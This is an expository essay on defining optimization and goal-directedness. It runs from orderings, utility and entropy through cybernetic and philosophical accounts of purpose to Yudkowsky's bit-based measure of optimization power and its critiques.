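# Defining optimization by the outcomes that are good for the optimizer

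## What it means to call an outcome good for an optimizer

Optimization, in the broad sense used here, is steering the future toward some outcomes and away from others. An optimizer is the part of the world that does the steering. A farmer who mends a tractor and ends the season with a field of corn is an optimizer, and so, on most accounts, is a thermostat that holds a room at 20 °C. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they work, generally agree that the concept is central but have not settled on an exact definition. *Optimization*, a wiki page from Dovetail, a research group in the field, summarizes it as steering the future into a smaller region of the space of possible states.

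One way to define an optimizer is by its results. An observer notes which outcomes a system brings about and treats those as good for it. It is unclear whether an observer can recognise or measure an optimizer this way, or whether the outcomes are good for the optimizer in any sense other than that it produces them. Discussing these problems requires some vocabulary, mostly from economics and information theory.

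### States and orderings

The state space of a system is the set of all conditions it could be in. For a heated room, a state might consist of the air temperature, whether the boiler is on, and the condition of the thermostat. The laws of physics carry each state into the next, and the resulting sequence of states is a trajectory. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft introduction to optimization*, treats these laws as deterministic, so only one trajectory follows from any given state.

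An ordering ranks states from worse to better. It must be transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. States can tie. If someone flips three coins and cares only about the number of heads, the eight possible sequences fall into four ranks, with the three sequences that have exactly two heads tied. An ordering is complete if it compares every pair of states, and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked.

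Altair cautions that an ordering need not be anybody's preference. Space probes that land in a crater roll to the bottom, and an observer can rank their positions by depth even though nothing in the crater prefers one position to another. Altair also cautions that a state's rank does not depend on what the state will lead to. If the ordering is "the rock sample is safely on Earth", a sample sitting in a rocket about to fly home ranks no higher than one that blew up after launch.

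### What a utility function adds

An ordering tells us which of two outcomes is better but not by how much, which matters when choosing between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. The first offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the second offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, we can replace the 5 with a 10 without changing that order. The second gamble then averages 5 and looks better.

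A utility function removes this freedom by using gambles to set the distances between outcomes. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff. We then offer the traveller a lottery between those two cities and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok gets 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would get 4. Both scales are equally correct, since a utility function is fixed only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. The value of any gamble is its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

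Altair argues that a measure of optimization needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, while other proposals use the full utility function. Even the full function determines only how an optimizer will choose, not how well off it is, which matters for the phrase "good for". For example, two travellers can have exactly the utilities above even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

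### Local optima and the Pareto frontier

A global optimum ranks at least as high as every other available point, while a local optimum only has to rank at least as high as the points near it. Defining a local optimum therefore requires a notion of distance between states as well as a ranking. For example, the function f(x) = −3x⁴ + 16x³ − 18x² has a peak of 0 at x = 0, dips to −5 at x = 1, then rises to a higher peak of 27 at x = 3. The global optimum is x = 3, and x = 0 is only a local optimum, but a climber who starts there and takes only small uphill steps will never leave.

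If a function is smooth, an observer can use calculus to test for a local optimum without seeing the whole curve. A point inside the range is a local optimum if the slope there is zero and the curve bends downward. Here the slope is zero at 0, 1 and 3. The second derivative, which measures the bending, is −36 at 0, +24 at 1 and −72 at 3, so the peaks at 0 and 3 are local optima and the dip at 1 is not.

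Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* uses the standard definition of a local optimum, which requires only that no nearby point be higher. Every point in the middle of a flat stretch therefore counts as a local optimum, even if the stretch is at the bottom of the curve. Calling a state a local optimum is a weak claim unless the function falls on both sides of it.

With more than one goal, there may be no single best option. LaValle, in *Multiobjective optimization*, gives an example with five actions, each of which has two costs:

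| Action | First cost | Second cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 |

Action 3 has lower costs than actions 2 and 4 on both measures. Action 1 has the same second cost as action 5 and a lower first cost. That leaves actions 1 and 3, and neither is better than the other without a view about which cost matters more. These two make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no available alternative is better on one goal and no worse on the others. Sometimes every action is on the frontier. For example, if an action is any number u between 0 and 1, and its costs are u and 1 − u, then lowering one cost always raises the other.

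### Bits and entropy

Suppose a room's temperature is equally likely to lie in any of eight bands. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right band, because each answer halves the candidates, from eight to four to two to one. Each halving is one bit. In general, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, which is 3 bits when p = 1/8.

Entropy is the average number of bits over all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Entropy, and Short Codes* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example with four states whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Someone who identifies the state by asking yes-or-no questions, starting with the most likely state, needs one question half the time, two a quarter of the time, and three otherwise. The average is 1.75 questions, so the entropy is 1.75 bits.

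A thermostat that confines the room to two of the eight temperature bands, equally likely, cuts the entropy from 3 bits to 1. A faulty device that confined the room to the two coldest bands, also equally likely, would cut it by the same amount. Entropy measures how narrow the range of outcomes is, not which outcomes are better. A narrow range of outcomes does not even imply an optimizer. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a small volume when the water could otherwise go anywhere, but which hardly anyone would call an optimizer.

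### One thermostat, three meanings

Consider a thermostat that turns a boiler on when the room is below 20 °C and off when it is above. On a winter day, an observer opens a window until the room falls to 15 °C, then shuts it, and the temperature climbs back. The observer next warms the room to 25 °C with a lamp and removes it, and the boiler stays off until the room has cooled to 20 °C. From these trials, the observer can infer an ordering in which temperatures closer to 20 °C are better for the thermostat. Economists do something similar with shoppers. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes revealed preference as an approach that infers preferences from observed choices rather than taking them as given.

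Calling an outcome good for the thermostat may mean only that the outcome ranks high in this revealed ordering. It may instead mean that the outcome benefits the thermostat itself, by keeping it in working order or, if a thermostat could have welfare, by increasing that welfare. Or it may mean that the thermostat has control in the resulting state, so that its actions affect what happens next.

An outcome that ranks high in an optimizer's ordering often also leaves the optimizer undamaged and in control, so these three meanings of "good" are easy to confuse. They can differ even for a thermostat. Suppose it is set to 20 °C. On a cold morning, the room is at 12 °C and the boiler has just come on. The thermostat is undamaged and has plenty of control, but the state ranks low. On a mild afternoon, the boiler is broken but the room is at 20 °C anyway. This state ranks highest and does the thermostat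 no harm, but the thermostat has no control over the temperature. Now suppose someone installs the thermostat in a sauna and sets it to 80 °C, although its plastic case softens at 70 °C. It has full control until it fails, and it ruins itself by bringing the sauna to the highest-ranked state.

The welfare reading is hardest to apply to something as simple as a thermostat. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that people start by attributing to one another basic desires such as survival, comfort and the absence of pain. A thermostat has few features that would justify attributing these desires to it. Dennett notes that it has no concept of heat, and that an engineer could connect the same mechanism to a water tank or a train to regulate the water level or the speed. This would completely change the ordering but almost nothing about what keeps the device in good repair, which is a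 strong reason not to infer welfare from the ordering. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* likewise separates optimization from welfare, counting a ball's roll downhill as optimization even though the ball has no experience of feeling good about it.

The readings are closer to each other for people, but they still differ. In a 1977 passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), the economist Amartya Sen complained that economists assign a person one preference ordering and then expect it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done and describe what they actually choose. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice rather than as the choice itself. A person can therefore report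 a judgement that their behaviour doesn't match, whereas an observer of a thermostat has only its behaviour and mechanism to go on.

### The threat of circularity

If we define "good for the system" by behaviour alone, as whatever the system brings about, then every system optimizes perfectly. When the boiler fails and the room drifts down to 9 °C, an observer could claim that 9 °C was the target all along and that the thermostat hit it exactly.

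Altair (2023), in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, states the problem in terms of orderings. If any ordering is allowed, an observer can put the last state of any trajectory at the top and conclude that the system was optimizing strongly toward it. The result looks impressive when measured in bits, since reaching the top state out of a million equally likely ones counts as about 20 bits, whichever state it is. Similarly, any behaviour fits some utility function. Sen's *Rational fools* criticises a similar move in economics, "definitional egoism", which treats people as always maximizing their own utility unless they are inconsistent.

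Dennett gives the example of a lectern described as a perfectly rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but Dennett says it adds nothing, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and the observer chose the beliefs and desires to fit. By this standard, an ordering of outcomes has to predict something new. "Closer to 20 °C is better" passes because it predicts what will happen the next time someone opens a window. The target of 9 °C fails once the weather changes.

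Altair's answer uses probability. Suppose one coin in ten thousand always lands heads and the rest are fair. A fair coin produces twenty heads in a row about once in a million tries, so an observer who sees such a run should put the odds at roughly a hundred to one that the coin is a trick coin. Now suppose the twenty flips come out jumbled, and trick coins are spread evenly across the more than one million possible sequences. A coin built to give exactly that jumble would fit the evidence perfectly, but such coins are so rare that the odds of a trick stay at one in ten thousand.

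Altair proposes to treat orderings the same way and give more weight to those with short descriptions. Description length here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. "Closer to 20 °C is better" needs only a short program. An ordering that ranks one exact arrangement of air molecules highest needs a program about as long as a full list of their positions. The measure depends on the choice of programming language, and Altair outlines the argument without giving a worked procedure for real systems. Altair also suggests checking more directly whether the system keeps reaching the same kind of state in other environments, and whether it contains sensors and some encoded criterion.

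These replies rule out targets that an observer invents after the fact. They do not show that reaching a target benefits the system, and under them, some very simple systems still qualify as optimizers. For example, a room with a broken boiler cools to the outdoor temperature from any warmer start. The ordering "closer to the outdoor temperature is better" is short and predicts correctly in any weather. Dovetail accepts that simple systems that settle into a fixed condition are optimizers, and holds that the more interesting optimizers are agents. A stricter definition would have to identify what the thermostat contributes that ordinary cooling does not.

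## Purpose in cybernetics and philosophy, from 1943

A thermostat and a room with a broken boiler can both settle at a steady temperature, but only the thermostat seems to have a purpose. Scientists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about what makes the difference. On one view, a goal is any end state that a system reaches in a particular way, such as by correcting its errors. On the other, the end state must also benefit something, usually the system itself.

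### Negative feedback

The modern form of the end-state view came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces it to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and a goal.

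*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. For a target-seeking torpedo, the final condition is contact with a ship, whether or not contact benefits the torpedo. The definition also separates a machine's purpose from its maker's. A clock is useful to its owner, but its behaviour is not purposeful, because its hands do not move toward any final condition.

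Negative feedback makes such behaviour possible. The difference between the current state and the goal controls the system's output, which reduces that difference. Suppose a ship's autopilot has to hold a course due east. If the ship swings six degrees to the left, the autopilot turns the rudder to the right. As the error shrinks, it turns the rudder back toward the centre so that the ship does not swing too far the other way. Positive feedback strengthens a signal instead of correcting it, as when an amplifier returns some of its output to its input with the same sign.

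This account avoids an old objection to teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes. The objection is that a future goal would have to cause present behaviour. In a feedback system, the present error causes the behaviour.

However, error correction alone does not separate the thermostat from the cooling room. A cooling room also reduces the difference between its temperature and the temperature outdoors, and does so faster when the difference is larger. Rosenblueth and colleagues do separate the two by also requiring purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy for its output. A boiler burns fuel to heat the room, and the thermometer reading only controls when it does so. In the cooling room, the temperature difference drives the heat out. But this requirement excludes too much. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a bird's soaring flight as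 passive because the wind supplies the energy, so a vulture that soars toward a carcass would not be acting purposefully.

### Persistence and plasticity

Other writers identified goals from behaviour, whatever its source of energy. The best-known versions of this approach come from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarizes it with two conditions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range to stay on course. A hunting falcon meets both conditions, since it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes direction when the prey runs. Researchers in agent foundations later took up a similar idea, describing systems that move into a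 small target set from a larger basin of attraction.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau illustrates the conditions with Nagel's example of blood, which in mammals is about 90% water. If an animal drinks, its kidneys remove water from the blood faster and its muscles release less water into it. If the animal sweats, its kidneys remove water more slowly and its muscles release more. The water content returns to about 90% from above or below, and after many kinds of disturbance.

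A pendulum that slows to a stop also meets both conditions, since it comes to rest at the bottom from any starting angle and returns there after a gust of wind. Nagel admitted that the conditions apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". To exclude the pendulum, he required the variables that govern a system to be independent of one another. The pendulum fails this requirement because the laws of mechanics determine how strongly gravity pulls it back from any given angle. No such law links the speed of a steam engine to its Watt governor, which has spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam. The two are linked only by how the engine is built, so if someone unhitches the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

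Bedau considers several conditions of this kind and finds a counterexample to each:

| Extra condition | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the end state | A steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles, which fail this condition because each responds only to the blood |
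| The system's own structure links disturbances to responses | A marble in a bowl, which loses the link if someone shatters the bowl |
| The link between disturbance and response is complex and indirect | A pendulum whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

The marble is the least convincing of these examples. Shattering the bowl removes the force that returns the marble to the centre, whereas disconnecting a governor leaves the engine running and only stops it from responding to its own speed. A defender of Nagel could therefore require the system to have a separate part that detects the disturbance and controls the response. This would exclude the bowl and the pendulums, but in some living systems it is hard to say which part detects the disturbance.

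One could also accept that pendulums have goals, much as Dovetail accepts simple systems as optimizers. Nagel rejected this because a term that applied to nearly every process would be useless. Bedau adds that we would then attribute the wrong goals to faulty systems. For example, a thermostat whose thermometer reads five degrees too low will hold the room at 25 °C when its dial is set to 20 °C. If we judged by persistence and plasticity alone, we would say its goal is 25 °C.

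### Goals that a system never reaches

The end-state view also has trouble with failed attempts to reach a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine built to hit a moving light. If it overshoots badly, the light gives it a stronger signal to turn back, and it overshoots further in the other direction. The swings grow until the machine misses the light. They compare the machine to a patient with cerebellar damage, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The patient clearly has a goal, even though the water spills every time.

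Tugby discusses a harder case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. There is no end state to observe, and the crouching fits many possible goals. The usual reply is that the cat was waiting for a mouse because it would have chased one if one had come out. Sommerhoff had already defined goal-directed behaviour by what would happen in other circumstances. But the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and it was not waiting for cream. Suppose also that the cat's owner would have put down some salmon at the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then have ignored the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. Adding "unless something interferes" does not help if interference means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, because the claim is then true of any goal.

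Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that causes these patterns without being reducible to them. A similar view of fragility holds that a glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, prefers to look for a state inside the system that represents the goal. The thermostat's dial setting still represents 20 °C when the boiler is broken and the room is at 9 °C, and a salmon can be heading for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. It is less clear that this approach works for a tadpole growing into a frog, which many biologists also consider goal-directed, because the tadpole's genes would have to represent the frog. Okasha therefore leaves open the possibility that people project goals onto processes that have little in common.

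None of these repairs requires the goal to be good for anything.

### Ashby's essential variables

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics, based his account on survival instead. An organism's essential variables are the quantities, such as body temperature and blood sugar, that must stay within certain limits for it to survive. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them within those limits. A person who is cold may shiver, put on a coat or go indoors. These actions have little in common except that they keep the body near 37 °C.

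An observer who uses only persistence and plasticity looks for whatever a system keeps steady, whereas Ashby's definition starts with what the system needs. These can differ. The thermostat in the sauna controls the air temperature, but its survival depends on the temperature of its own case.

In 1947 Ashby built a machine called the Homeostat to demonstrate how a system could adapt. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes it as four connected units that searched for a pattern of electrical currents that could resist outside disturbances. When a current went beyond its limits, the machine changed its connections at random until it found a stable arrangement. But Ashby chose the limits, and crossing one did not damage the machine. The Homeostat showed how a system can keep variables within limits, but not what would make those limits good for the machine.

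### Bedau's argument from value

The philosopher Mark Bedau argues that value is what the pendulum lacks. He develops this view more fully in "Where's the Good in Teleology?" (1992), and *Goal-directed systems and the good* applies it to the marble in the bowl. Left alone, the marble has no goal. Suppose an animal has an organ of balance made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and stays upright by keeping the marble at the bottom. The marble moves just as before, but its movement now helps the animal and is part of a system with a goal. The same is true if a person uses the marble and bowl to test whether a table is steady. Bedau concludes that physical dynamics alone cannot determine whether a system has a goal.

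In Bedau's account, X is good for Y only if:

- Y has interests of its own;
- those interests do not depend on how anyone else values Y; and
- X promotes those interests or is part of them.

On this account, keeping something in existence is not enough to benefit it. Water is good for a plant because the plant can be better or worse off, but it is not good for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool cannot continue without it.

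An obvious objection is that the animal and the person already have goals, so the marble may get its direction from them and not from the benefit. Bedau replies that a marble and bowl inside a large, complicated solar system would still have no goal. This shows that complexity is not enough, but a solar system does not correct errors the way an animal does. A fairer test would be a system with feedback that benefits nobody, such as a thermostat that came together by accident in an empty building. Supporters of the end-state view would say that this thermostat has a goal, because they judge a system by its organisation and not its origin. Bedau would have to say that it has none. Bedau can more easily say that an ordinary thermostat in an abandoned house has a goal, because he allows that a system may have one if a suitable person merely believed or intended it to be valuable.

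That allowance weakens the connection between a goal and a benefit. *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology* (2022) raises a similar problem for the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, whose position Bedau considers close to this one. It argues that "good" means desired for a person's purposes or an artefact's function, but beneficial for a biological function. It also distinguishes being good from appearing good.

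Bedau's account could also be circular. If a system's goals depend on what is good for it, and what is good for it depends on its natural goals, neither explains the other. Bedau replies that one can combine the account with a different theory of value, and that even concepts that depend on each other can be informative. This may be enough for understanding the concepts, but an observer who wants to identify a system's goals still needs an independent way to find out what is good for it.

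### Self-maintenance and viability

Self-maintenance is one candidate for what makes an outcome good for a system. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions according to its own norms. A person with a Parkinson's tremor fails the third condition, because they cause the movement without regulating it by any norm. A kitten warmed by its mother fails the second, because the mother is the one acting to meet its need. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three.

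The norms come from how a living thing is organised. A cell is a network of chemical processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. A process separated from the network would run down. The network also depends on its surroundings, so some conditions allow it to continue and others destroy it. These viability conditions make success and failure possible. A planet, by contrast, cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify as an agent, because it does not produce or repair its own parts and its standard of success comes from whoever set the dial.

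Barandiaran and colleagues extend norms beyond biological survival, because a self-sustaining network might also consist of patterns of brain activity or social habits. This makes the account more flexible, but it can leave one person with conflicting norms. If a smoking habit sustains itself, for example, another cigarette helps maintain the habit but harms the smoker.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn self-maintenance into a number. They define a system's viability at a later time τ as the negative of its entropy:

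V = −S = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ. If the system is equally likely to be in any of eight states, its viability is −3 bits. If it is certain to be in one particular state, its viability is 0, the highest possible value.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use entropy because most arrangements of a living thing's atoms are not alive. By one estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. A system that could be in almost any state is therefore very unlikely to be alive. But low entropy does not guarantee survival, since a bacterium frozen solid also has low entropy. They also consider a more direct measure, the probability that a system is in a state where it can still maintain itself, but researchers often cannot specify those states.

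A rock can stay intact for centuries, so viability alone does not distinguish an agent from a rock. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore measure how much a system's viability depends on information about its environment, by comparing its actual viability with what it would be if someone scrambled that information. Moving rocks from one field to another hardly changes how long they last, but birds that have stored food are more likely to starve if they are moved to random places, because they no longer know where their food is.

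They also simulate an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent knows where the food is, which is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information. It can eat any food within one step, so it does not need to distinguish between the middle three locations, and only about 1.37 bits affect its survival. Scrambling all of its information lowers its viability by about 22.1 bits after five steps. In another version, the agent moves away from the food, and its information has negative value.

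This lets the observer say that a system has made a mistake, but the researcher still chooses the viability function, the boundary of the system, the starting probabilities and the time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, but argue that viability is still less arbitrary than a utility function, because it applies to any physical system and continued existence is almost always necessary for high utility.

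### Survival as the standard

A system can reliably reach an outcome that destroys it, as when a moth flies into a flame. Okasha writes that Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr would both count an insect's flight toward light as goal-directed, and neither persistence nor plasticity requires the insect to survive. Someone who defines goals by survival can reply that the moth has made a mistake and that its information about the light has negative value. But whether the value is negative depends on which environments the researcher includes. If a response to light helps moths navigate on dark nights, it could have positive value on average over those nights and negative value on nights with open flames, even though the moth's mechanism would be the same on both.

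Supporters of the end-state view can separate the goal from the benefit. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day in response to light. The philosopher Larry Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can test with lamps. The benefit is probably something that usually accompanies the right level of light, such as safety from predators. Similarly, light could be the moth's goal even though reaching it is sometimes fatal.

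A Pacific salmon swims upstream to the place where it hatched, spawns and dies. This is hard to call a mistake, because the salmon's ancestors reproduced in the same way. On the end-state view, its goal is to reach the stream and spawn. If the standard is the individual's survival, spawning is a failure. A defender of the value view can say that reproduction is also part of the salmon's good, and evolutionary biologists often describe an organism's overall goal as survival and reproduction. But a defender who says this gives up self-maintenance as the standard and needs a separate reason to count reproduction as a benefit to the salmon. The defender could instead say that the offspring benefit. But if an observer may choose any beneficiary after seeing the outcome, almost any outcome will be good for something, and the definition becomes circular again.

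A guided missile is the hardest case for defining an optimizer's good as its survival, because the missile destroys itself when it works as intended. So does the torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues used to illustrate purpose. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure would probably assign negative value to the missile's information about its target, because a missile without that information would be more likely to miss and stay intact. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that a missile is not an agent, because its norms belong to its designers. Bedau could say that hitting the target benefits the people who fired the missile, or at least that they intended it to.

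But a weapon's goal can differ from what its makers intended. Tugby cites a 1950 paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon might be organised to kill innocent people, against its designer's wishes. Such a weapon would still correct its course toward its victims, although hitting them would benefit neither the weapon nor its designer. The end-state view can account for this case because it identifies the goal from what the weapon tracks. It still has difficulty with the pendulum, which also returns to its course after a disturbance. One way to distinguish the weapon from the pendulum without appealing to benefit is to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and measure how much each system does to bring about its end state.

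## Optimization power as the improbability of doing so well, 2008

In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, measured an optimizer by how unlikely a random choice would be to produce something at least as good as the optimizer's result. He reasoned that most arrangements of matter are useless for any given purpose. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would even be a vehicle. He developed the idea the following month in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

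### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation requires an ordering of the outcomes and a measure, which gives a size to any set of them. If the number of outcomes is finite, the simplest measure is to count them. An observer then:

- collects every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one reached;
- divides the size of this set by the size of the whole; and
- takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the result.

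Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, with no ties, and a system reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good as that, a share of 1/4, so the system scores −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits. The worst would score 0, because all eight are at least as good. Ties lower the score. If someone flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible, four of the eight sequences have two or more heads, so getting exactly two heads scores only 1 bit.

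Because the scale is logarithmic, scores on unrelated tasks add up. If the chance of doing as well on one task is 1/4 and the chance on another is 1/8, the chance of doing as well on both is 1/32. The separate scores are 2 and 3 bits, and the joint score is 5 bits. A high score does not require the best possible outcome. The atoms in a Corolla could make a faster and safer car, so Yudkowsky calls the Corolla optimized but not optimal.

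Counting treats every outcome as equally likely, which can give absurd results. A participant in an online discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break. If an observer ranks the first outcome highest, any system at all appears to be a superb optimizer. To avoid this, the measure can use the probabilities that the outcomes would have had without optimization, as *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests. MacDermott calls these probabilities the default distribution, and interprets them as an observer's beliefs about what will happen if the optimizer does nothing or takes some default action. The formula is then:

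optimization power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the probability under the default distribution. Suppose someone builds a robot to tidy a room, and believes the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048 without it. If the robot tidies the room, its optimization power is 11 bits, since 2048 is 2¹¹. Counting the two outcomes, tidy and untidy, would give only 1 bit.

An action may lead to several outcomes, so its score is an average, weighted by how likely the action makes each one:

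optimization power of action a = Σ pₐ(x) × optimization power of x

If the robot succeeds three times out of four, scoring 11 bits for a success and 0 for a failure, its average score is 8.25 bits. But chance alone also produces a positive average. If eight ranked outcomes are equally likely and nothing is steering, the average score is about 1.1 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out in *Optimisation Measures* (2023) that the average is zero only when the worst outcome is certain. An observer therefore has to compare a low score with what chance would give before attributing it to optimization.

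### Finding the ordering

The score depends on how the outcomes are ranked, which the formula takes as given. If the robot's builder had wanted an untidy room, the tidy room would score 0 bits, because both possible outcomes would be at least as good as a tidy one. An observer who does not know the ranking has to infer it, and it would be circular to assume that whatever happened ranks highest.

Yudkowsky's solution is for the observer to use some of the evidence to infer the ordering and some to infer how powerful the optimizer is, then use both conclusions to predict further events. The predictions have to improve enough to justify the added complexity of assuming that there is an optimizer at all. Yudkowsky measures this complexity by the length of a message. A hypothesis is worth stating if it shortens the total message, which includes both the hypothesis and the observations described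 with its help.

For example, suppose an observer reports each morning whether a room is tidy. If tidiness has a probability of 1/2048, an efficient code uses 11 bits to report it, so thirty tidy mornings take 330 bits. Explaining that a robot tidies the room every night takes 100 bits, but each tidy morning then takes almost no bits to report. For five tidy mornings, the explanation makes the message longer, because reporting them directly takes only 55 bits. For thirty, it saves about 230 bits.

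The same test rules out targets invented after the fact. A claim that a mind wanted one exact jumble of coin flips has to specify every flip, so it is no shorter than the sequence itself. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky similarly gives a very low starting probability to the hypothesis that a lottery "wanted" six particular numbers to win.

Even if describing a system by its goal shortens the message, the goal is unnecessary when a simpler description would do. If a coin always lands heads, an observer can say so without adding that the coin wants to land heads. Yudkowsky argues that goals are useful for prediction when an observer can predict where a system will end up, even after disturbing it, but cannot predict the steps in between. A weak chess player can be confident that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will win, but cannot predict its moves. With billiard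 balls, an observer usually has to work out every collision to know where the balls will stop.

This gives a reason to exclude the pendulum, since its path is as easy to predict as its resting place. But this reason depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person's brain as if it were a machine, without needing to mention the person's goals.

Sometimes an observer can recognize optimization without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery with flexible cables that carry large currents without resistance at high temperatures. The cables solve the problem of moving electricity extremely well, whatever the aliens used it for. Other systems have no consistent ordering of outcomes. In evolution, one version of a gene may displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Yudkowsky concludes that an observer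 cannot describe this cycle as optimization.

Yudkowsky also says that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence for an optimizer. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an exception. Suppose an observer knows that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and then sees an outcome worth 10 bits. The chance of doing at least this well by default is only 1/1024, but the outcome is still evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done much better. The observer therefore needs to know how likely the outcome is with an optimizer as well as without one.

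### Time, resources and easy problems

Under this measure, a program that takes a century to find the best route through a city gets the same score as one that finds it in a second. Tim Tyler, commenting on Yudkowsky's first article, objected that a measure that ignores time, resources and the number of options tried will usually rate exhaustive search, which checks every option, as the best algorithm.

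Yudkowsky describes optimization power as the ability to shape the world, and intelligence as the ability to do so efficiently. Optimization power doesn't take into account the resources used, so he suggests dividing it by them to measure intelligence. By this standard, evolution is powerful but stupid, because it took billions of years and an entire planet of organisms to produce its results.

He soon conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence* that the division was "handwaving". Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits using a trillion arithmetic operations and another achieves 80 bits using two trillion. The ratios are equal, but Yudkowsky thought the second mind was probably better designed. Bits are logarithmic, so random guessing takes about a thousand tries to reach 10 bits and about a million to reach 20. Going from 40 bits to 80 would take about a trillion times as many guesses, so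 a mind that does it with only twice as much computation is searching far more cleverly. Yudkowsky suggested that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which would compare minds by what they achieve with the same resources and leave some pairs unranked.

Shane Legg, who was working on definitions of machine intelligence and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a different problem in his comments on *Optimization*. He argued that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if every step uphill leads toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be almost impossible to find if nothing indicates where it is.

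Phil Goetz, another commenter, gave the example of looking for the point closest to zero. If the options are the whole numbers from −500 to 500, a program that prints 0 scores about 10 bits. If the options are sets of three such numbers, a program that prints three zeros scores about 30 bits, although the task is barely harder. Legg concluded that a very simple program could get an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

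Yudkowsky replied that how hard a problem feels depends on who is solving it. Following a slope to its lowest point seems trivial to a modern programmer but might have seemed hard to Archimedes. Yudkowsky also distinguished the work of writing a program from the work the program does. Deep Blue's programmers built it once, but it has to steer every game it plays. So to compare optimization power in chess, we should compare Garry Kasparov, the world champion Deep Blue beat, with Deep Blue rather than with its programmers.

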